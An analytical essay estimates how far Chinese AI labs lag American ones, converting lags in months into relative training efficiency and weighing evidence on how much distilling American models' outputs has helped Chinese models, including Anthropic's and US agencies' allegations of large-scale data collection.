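Estimates of a four-month lag and a nine-month lag could both be right if they refer to different dates. On the preliminary ECI, K3 was 5.3 months behind when it was released. By 27 November, nearly ten months had passed since American labs overtook K3's score. The lag on that date would be shorter if K3.1 Pro or another later Chinese model scored higher than K3.

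### From months to effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used. Suppose the leader's compute grows g-fold a year and its methods become a-fold more efficient a year. Its effective compute then grows by a factor of g × a each year. A follower that is L years behind has the effective compute that the leader had L years ago:

follower's effective compute = leader's effective compute / (g × a)^L

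If the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, then

follower's efficiency / leader's efficiency = R / (g × a)^L

As an illustration, take g = 5, a = 3, a lag of seven months and a tenfold difference in compute:

(5 × 3)^(7/12) = 4.9

10 / 4.9 = 2.1

The follower would be about twice as efficient as the leader. Seven months ago, the leader had 2.6 times less compute than it has today. The follower now matches the leader's capability from that time with a tenth of the leader's current compute, which is 3.9 times less than the leader had then. The leader's own methods have improved 1.9-fold since then, so the follower's advantage is 3.9 divided by 1.9, or about two.

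If methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, seven months of progress amounts to a factor of 9.8, and the two labs are about equally efficient. The next table shows the follower's efficiency relative to the leader's for different lags and rates of improvement in methods, still assuming fivefold compute growth and a tenfold difference in compute.

| Lag | a = 3 | a = 10 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
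| 1.5 months (Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis) | 7.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 5.3 months (Kimi K3, preliminary ECI) | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 8 months (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, CAISI) | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The same measurements could therefore mean that Chinese labs are seven times as efficient as American ones or a fifth as efficient.

The formula also gives the lag we should expect if both labs are equally efficient. With a tenfold difference in compute and g = 5, the expected lag is 10.2 months if methods improve threefold a year and 7.1 months if they improve tenfold. This weakens Exponential View's argument that the compute gap alone would put Chinese labs 2 to 3 years behind. A tenfold gap would cause a lag that long only if the leader's effective compute grew just 2.2- to 3.2-fold a year, which is less than Epoch AI's estimate for the growth of training compute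 alone.

The compute inputs are also uncertain. The tenfold figure is an estimate of labs' total compute, while g = 5 is close to the growth rate of final training runs, and a consistent calculation would use the same kind of compute for both. On Epoch AI's central estimates, GPT-5's final run used about seven times as much compute as V4-Pro's. Using a ratio of seven instead of ten, with a = 3 and a seven-month lag, reduces the follower's advantage from 2.1-fold to 1.4-fold. The advantage would be larger if final runs at the frontier have recently stopped growing, which is possible given the small size of GPT-5's run.

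An analyst can use the slope of a scaling curve instead of estimating g and a separately. At 14 ECI points a year, a seven-month lag equals 8.2 points. Llama 3.1 gains 9.3 points from each tenfold increase in compute, so 8.2 points corresponds to a factor of 7.6 in effective compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be 1.3 times as efficient as the leader. At Gemma 2's slope of 4.3 points, the factor is about 80, and the same follower would be only about an eighth as efficient.

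This shortcut converts the lag back into a score gap and then converts the gap into compute, so a lag in months adds no information about efficiency to what is already in the scores. Like other comparisons of capability, the shortcut is weak because nobody knows the slope of scores against compute for the leading labs.

### How fast methods improve

Ho and colleagues estimated a in two steps. They assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F as

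capability = k ln F + b

where k is the slope and b measures the quality of the methods. They took k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, whose average was 0.168. With that slope, they calculated b for each frontier model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability is then

a = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

With a = 6 and the other illustrative inputs unchanged, a follower seven months behind would be 1.4 times as efficient as the leader. As a rises from 1 to 50, the full range given for it, this ratio falls from 3.9 to 0.4.

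Most of this uncertainty comes from the slope, k. Estimating k from only the first Llama family gives a 5-fold efficiency improvement a year, while Llama 2 gives 4-fold and Llama 3.1 gives 20-fold. With a flatter slope, extra compute explains less of the progress and better methods explain more. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out.

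Other estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The lower figure, about 3-fold a year, comes from research on language models up to 2023 and covers only pre-training. Reasoning models and other post-training advances have since added to progress, so the current rate is probably higher.

The highest estimates measure catch-up progress, which is how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing result falls. For example, DeepSeek-V2 nearly matched GPT-4's ECI 14 months later with about a twentieth of the compute, a 14-fold saving per year. But GPT-4's compute is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, so the yearly saving could be anywhere from about 2-fold to 100-fold.

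Repeating this calculation at many levels of capability, with models from 2023 to 2025, gives a median of 16-fold a year or a weighted average of about 60-fold. Results for single levels range from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold. The highest come from levels that an inefficient model reached first. For example, Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it a week later with about a tenth of the compute, although methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Removing Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B lowers the average to 44-fold and leaves the median at about 16-fold.

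Catch-up estimates may also be too high for other reasons. Newer models use more compute while answering, which the training figures leave out, and their developers may have tuned them to the benchmarks. Some were also distilled, meaning they learned from the outputs of stronger models. But Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, so it may understate how quickly followers can reduce the compute they need.

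The conversion formula requires the rate at which the leader's own methods improve. A catch-up rate instead measures how much less compute followers typically need to repeat something a leader has already done. At a catch-up rate of 60-fold a year, a typical follower would need about 11 times less compute than the leader had needed seven months earlier. The follower in the example needed only 3.9 times less, so it would be less efficient than a typical follower but could still be more efficient than the leader.

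The estimate of 6-fold a year is a better guide to the leader's own progress than 60-fold. Ho and colleagues also found a rate of about 9-fold a year, with a range from 3 to 40, for the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable. At rates of 6-fold to 9-fold a year, a seven-month lag and a tenfold compute gap would make the follower 1.4 to 1.1 times as efficient as the leader. The inputs are too uncertain to establish such a small advantage.

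### Unreleased models and changes of pace

All of these lags start from public release dates, but a lab has a model before its customers do. Anthropic launched Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, six weeks after making a version available to its employees. The true lag between labs is therefore

lag by release date + leader's delay before release − follower's delay before release

If American labs typically waited six weeks and Chinese labs released their models immediately, a seven-month lag would really be 8.4 months. With a = 3, the follower's advantage would fall from 2.1-fold to 1.5-fold. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing at American labs could add about a month to the lag. It also argues that legal uncertainty about models with dangerous cyber and weapons-related capabilities led OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their strongest models.

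A stronger unreleased model does not by itself change the backward-looking lag. K3 is well below Mythos Preview, so the date when American labs passed K3's level stays the same whether or not Mythos Preview counts. An unreleased model matters much more for the forward-looking lag, because it raises the level that Chinese labs have to reach. It can also distort the efficiency calculation if an analyst combines its compute with a lag based on released models.

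A lag of a given number of months also represents a larger capability gap when progress is faster. Ho and colleagues found that frontier capability rose by 0.35 points a year on their scale before April 2024 and by 0.69 afterwards, so a seven-month lag was worth about 0.2 points before the change and 0.4 after it. If the scaling slope stayed the same, the effective-compute factor for the later lag is roughly the square of the earlier one. Epoch AI's average lag covers both periods, so no single growth rate can convert it correctly. thezvi makes a similar point about K3, writing that "the months are denser now" even though the gap is fewer months than before.

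The pace may have changed again. In November 2026, the independent evaluator METR estimated from internal data that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the increase to AI helping with the research.

Suppose a leader and a follower both gain 14 ECI points a year and are seven months apart, a gap of about 8 points. If the leader then doubles its pace and the follower does not, the gap grows to 22 points after a year. The backward-looking lag rises only to 9.5 months, because the leader gained those 22 points quickly. The forward-looking lag rises to 19 months if the follower keeps its pace.

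In the efficiency formula, doubling the leader's pace has the same effect as doubling the lag. With the illustrative values g = 5 and a = 3, a seven-month lag corresponds to a factor of 24 at twice the pace, instead of 4.9. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would then be less than half as efficient as the leader, instead of twice as efficient. METR's estimate covers one company and one kind of task, so it does not justify using the faster rate for every American lab. But an analyst who applied the rate from 2024 and 2025 to Anthropic in late 2026 would probably overestimate how efficient its Chinese rivals are.

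## Efficiency gained by training on rivals' outputs

Both the Chinese lead at equal compute and the efficiency that analysts infer from a short lag depend on counting only the compute that each developer used itself. A lab that distils a rival's model also benefits from the compute the rival used to train it, which the lab's own 6ND does not include.

The source of a lab's efficiency matters most for predictions about the frontier. Suppose a Chinese lab matches an American rival's earlier models with a third of the compute, and the whole saving comes from training on American outputs. If the lab then obtained as many chips as its rival, it would not keep a threefold advantage. As its models approached the strongest American ones, the lab would gain less from training on their outputs, and its scaling curve would flatten. A curve fitted to its earlier models would therefore overstate what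 the lab could do alone at the frontier.

The amount of borrowed compute depends on how an analyst counts it. If a model with 100 billion active parameters generates 100 billion tokens of training text, this takes 2 × 10²² FLOP, only 0.2% of the compute for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training. Adding the rival's entire training run would give a far larger figure, but the rival would have trained that model for its own customers anyway. For comparing efficiency, the useful quantity is the extra compute the borrowing lab would have needed to reach the same scores without its rival's outputs. Estimating this requires experiments, because it can't be determined from a model's files.

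### How distillation transfers capability

In ordinary pre-training, a model learns from one correct answer at each position in a text, the token that actually came next. Distillation, as researchers originally defined it, gives the smaller "student" model the larger "teacher" model's probabilities for every possible next token. The student minimises

L = −Σ p_T(v) ln p_S(v)

where p_T(v) and p_S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v. If the teacher gives "river" 60% and "stream" 30%, a single example shows the student that both words fit.

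Companies that sell access to a model mostly return only text, so a rival usually has to train on its written answers. People now also call this distillation, although Epoch AI considers the name inaccurate.

Written answers are useful mainly because they contain worked solutions. Suppose a student model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, while a stronger model solves it half the time. In reinforcement learning, the student's developer has to generate about 100 attempts to get one success to train on. Getting a solution from the stronger model takes about two attempts, which run on someone else's chips.

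In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that most of the benefit of distillation comes during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a pre-trained model imitates written examples. A typical dataset has around a million prompts. Distillation helps most when a lab enters a field where its own models are weak, such as research-level physics. The lab then has to generate and filter more examples and run extensive reinforcement learning before its model is competitive. Lambert doubts that Chinese labs use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because doing so would cost too much and help too little.

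Distillation adds little to an estimate of a developer's training compute. DeepSeek trained its Qwen2.5 students on about 800,000 of R1's outputs, or 4 billion tokens at around 5,000 per output. One pass through that text takes 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP for the 32-billion-parameter student. If Alibaba pre-trained the underlying Qwen model on as many tokens as the 72-billion-parameter version, that pre-training took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 4,500 times as much.

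### What the experiments measured

R1 scored 79.8% on the mathematics contest AIME, 97.3% on MATH and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond. The table shows each student model's score as a share of R1's. For GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25%, the share counts only the points above 25% for both models.

| Student's parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | 91% | 97% | 80% |
| 14B | 87% | 97% | 73% |
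| 7B | 70% | 95% | 52% |
| 1.5B | 36% | 86% | 19% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scored nearly as high as its teacher, R1, on MATH, but on GPQA Diamond its advantage over guessing was only about half of R1's. Epoch AI found that distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA Diamond and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

Part of that difference comes from converting scores into compute, because the same gain corresponds to more compute where the slope is flatter. The slopes fitted to these four students are 1.6 on GPQA Diamond and 0.9 on MATH, so a gain of 1.2 log-odds would count as a 5.6-fold compute saving on GPQA Diamond and a 22-fold saving on MATH. The subjects also differ, because worked examples can teach a method for solving competition problems, but science questions also require facts, which a small model has less room to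 store.

Only part of these savings came from transferring R1's abilities. The original Qwen2.5 models did not reason at length, so some of the improvement came simply from teaching them to do so. Their developer might have achieved some of that with reinforcement learning. A cleaner experiment would train one copy of a model on a teacher's answers and another copy on its own successful attempts, and count all the compute used for each.

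The largest student has 32 billion parameters, close to R1's 37 billion active ones, and its pre-training took about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's. It still scored below R1 on all three tests. Distillation let it skip most of the reinforcement learning that R1 went through, but did not reduce its pre-training compute below R1's.

Evidence from Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI in the United States, covers more benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that the model outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. At equal size, the 6ND formula makes that a sixfold reduction in training compute. Because distillation was only one part of the Olmo 3 recipe, Epoch treats sixfold as an upper limit on distillation's contribution.

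As with Nvidia's Minitron models, most of a measured saving in training compute can disappear once an analyst counts the compute used to train the parent model. A company that could start from someone else's parent model would keep most of that saving. But Minitron reused its parent's weights, so its savings do not apply to a lab that has only the text a rival's model produces.

### Several-fold, but probably not tenfold

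In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that distillation could reduce the compute a lab needs for a broad range of abilities severalfold, but probably not tenfold. It therefore expected distillation to narrow a tenfold compute gap without closing it. A lab that wants only a narrow skill could save more.

Epoch gives four reasons for not expecting more:

- Students lose abilities as they shrink. Epoch would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad capabilities.
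- Developers may tune distilled models to particular benchmarks, which makes the measured saving too large.
- The leading labs can keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers.
- A model that reasons well in many settings generally needs large-scale reinforcement learning, which the follower has to pay for itself.

The "several-fold" estimate is a judgement drawn from a few dissimilar cases, and Epoch acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The saving was in tokens for Olmo 3 and apparently in parameters for OpenAI's mini models, and Epoch is unsure how either converts to total compute. None of its examples compares a Chinese model trained on American outputs with the same model trained without them.

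The effect may also be shrinking. Lambert argues that imitation accounted for much more of a model's improvement over its pre-trained version before developers scaled up reinforcement learning. A smaller model's outputs also often make better training data than those of the most capable model, and the teams behind Olmo and a similar open project struggled to update their recipes to use the strongest models. If the same holds for Chinese labs, one that lost access to American flagships could switch to an open model and lose only part of the benefit.

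Lambert has a stake in this debate. He is the post-training lead at the Allen Institute for AI, according to aiproem's *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, and the institute's open models rely on distillation. But that work also gives him direct experience of how hard it is to turn a teacher model's answers into a competitive model.

### What American companies and agencies allege

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Mahmood's written testimony to a US House committee describes a memo from the same month in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of similar conduct. Anthropic later accused Alibaba too, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October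 2026 report by the American think tank SCSP.

The last column of the next table assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, a rough figure that Epoch AI takes from Lambert.

| Developer | Exchanges alleged by Anthropic | Approximate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 288 billion |

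If these counts are right, MiniMax and Alibaba had far more text than the 4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to distil R1, and enough to noticeably improve a model's post-training. DeepSeek got less than half that amount from Claude. Anthropic says DeepSeek also asked Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, but Lambert thinks there were too few samples to have a substantial effect.

SCSP labels the counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. Anthropic attributed the accounts using its own records, which outsiders cannot inspect. Even an exact count would measure only how much text the labs collected. In its announcement, Anthropic does not estimate how much any Chinese model improved or how much compute its developer saved.

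Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, says distillation gives Chinese labs near-frontier capability "at a fraction of the cost". The White House had made a similar charge in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Anthropic sells the product that it says its rivals are copying, and it supports export controls on chips. It argues that if Chinese progress depends on American models, that progress is not evidence that the controls have failed.

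In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in a joint advisory (2026), accusing those four companies, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. In the summary, they write that the practice significantly shortens development and lowers its cost, without saying by how much. The agencies' task is to protect American technology, and they published the advisory to persuade companies to strengthen their defences.

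Some of the advisory's details are hard to reconcile with release dates. It says DeepSeek used a list of American models to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025, after the first versions of V3 and R1. GPT-5, also listed, came out that August. DeepSeek could have used these models only for later versions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were available in time for the original R1, but neither reasons at length, so they are an unlikely source of its reasoning ability.

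The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, buying 4 billion tokens of this data would cost only $40,000. The larger omission would be the cost of training the American models that generated the data, which DeepSeek did not pay.

The agencies say in their advisory that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the release dates make any effect on K3 unlikely. Both could be partly right if Moonshot collected the data late in K3's development and gained little from it.

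### The Chinese reply and the published record

Osmonbekov reports that China's foreign ministry called the agencies' accusations "groundless" and attributed the country's progress to its own science and technology. Chinese officials had responded differently in private, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation from November. When American officials raised the issue at talks in Chengdu in July, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitment.

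An American official told Reuters that the US government sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side offered a measurement. The US government has an interest in showing that the gap would be wider without copying, and people close to Chinese developers may want to defend the developers' work.

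Reuters also reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. Chinese researchers' own papers are better evidence that they used rivals' outputs than a rival's accusation. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described further training Qwen2.5-72B on 10,750 examples in two languages, made from about 5,000 selected answers from OpenAI's o1. They warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on more advanced labs' breakthroughs. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models.

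These papers show that Chinese researchers trained on outputs from American models, sometimes in small amounts, but not how much distillation contributed to any flagship model. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but does not tell companies to distil American models.

### Borrowing within and between countries

American labs distil as well. Anthropic says frontier labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. Like models trained on a rival's outputs, these look very efficient if an analyst counts only the compute of their own training runs (6ND). But the lab also paid to train the teacher model, so an analyst who compares development budgets instead of single runs will count that compute too.

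A lab that owns the teacher model can also use forms of distillation that an outsider would struggle to copy. Meta trained some Llama 4 models alongside a much larger teacher that was still in training, so the students were trained on as much data as the teacher. A rival that buys a model's text through a public service gets far less information about that model.

Copying a method is different from copying outputs, because the copier still has to train a model with its own compute. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team that knew only the broad outline of the design had built a similar system, RoseTTAFold. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on an accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and Epoch estimates that it used about half as much compute. Several labs also produced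 reasoning models within months of OpenAI announcing o1.

Epoch doubts that copied methods can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it. At the 15-fold annual growth used earlier to illustrate lags, the leader's effective compute would double in those three months. The research budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai also suggest that they still have to pay for experiments despite copying.

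Methods and models also travel from China to the United States. DeepSeek published its attention design and its reinforcement learning algorithm, and American labs are free to use both. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers are building products on Chinese open models. Labs in the two countries may also train on text from each other's models. Some analysts trace a model's influences through the words it overuses, and their results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. Epoch has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves.

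### Correcting a measured advantage

Suppose a Chinese model is e times as efficient as an American one, measured by the compute of their own training runs. If distilling American models reduced the compute it needed by a factor of d, then

advantage from the developer's own methods = e / d

With d = 3, a twofold advantage becomes 0.67, so the Chinese lab's own methods would be a third less efficient than its rival's. A fivefold advantage becomes 1.7. The table also covers a smaller distillation effect and one equal to the Olmo 3 upper limit.

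| Measured advantage | After removing a factor of 1.5 | A factor of 3 | A factor of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.83 |

At Llama 3.1's slope, a threefold compute saving equals 4.4 ECI points, the same as the gap between Qwen3-235B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b. If R1 gained a threefold saving from American outputs, removing that saving would reduce its estimated fivefold advantage over o1 to 1.7-fold.

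If the measured advantage and the distillation factor could each be off by a factor of 2 in either direction, and the errors are independent, the combined error is a factor of about 2.7. After correcting for distillation, the fivefold advantage could then be anything from 0.6 to 4.4, and the twofold advantage anything from 0.25 to 1.8. Both ranges include 1, so an analyst could not say which lab has the better methods in either case.

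The right factor also depends on what the Chinese lab would have done instead. If distilling an open model would have cut its compute by a factor of 2, American closed models contributed only a factor of 3 / 2 = 1.5, and the first column of corrected figures applies. The correction also changes if the American model was distilled from a larger one. To compare training recipes, an analyst should remove the distillation gain from both models. If the aim is to compare what each company could achieve alone, the analyst should leave in the American company's gain but count the compute it spent on the teacher.

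Release dates offer a weak check on the size of d. Three of the six matched pairs of open models include Qwen models released before late 2024, when the agencies allege the campaigns began. The median adjusted Chinese lead was 2.4 ECI points in those pairs and 4.9 points in the three later ones. At Llama 3.1's slope, that increase is equivalent to a factor of 1.9 in compute. Distillation could explain the increase, but so could real improvements in Chinese methods or the weakness of Llama 4 Scout, which appears in one of the later pairs. The agencies also say "at least" late 2024, so the earlier models may have learned from American outputs too. SCSP likewise concludes that benchmark data alone cannot separate Chinese labs' own progress from gains from distillation.

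In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) list American contributions to Chinese models besides distillation: smuggled chips, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage, returning researchers and the use of American models to speed up research. They ask how the gap would change if American labs slowed down. A lab that depends on distillation would then slow down somewhat too, because the models it distills from would improve more slowly.

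If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and its methods improve threefold, its effective compute grows 15-fold, so a factor of 3 equals ln 3 / ln 15 = 0.41 years of progress, or about five months. Losing a threefold benefit from distillation, with nothing to replace it, would lengthen a seven-month lag to about twelve months, the low end of the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic thinks the United States could secure by restricting both distillation and Chinese access to chips. If methods improve tenfold a year instead, the lag would rise only to a little over ten months.
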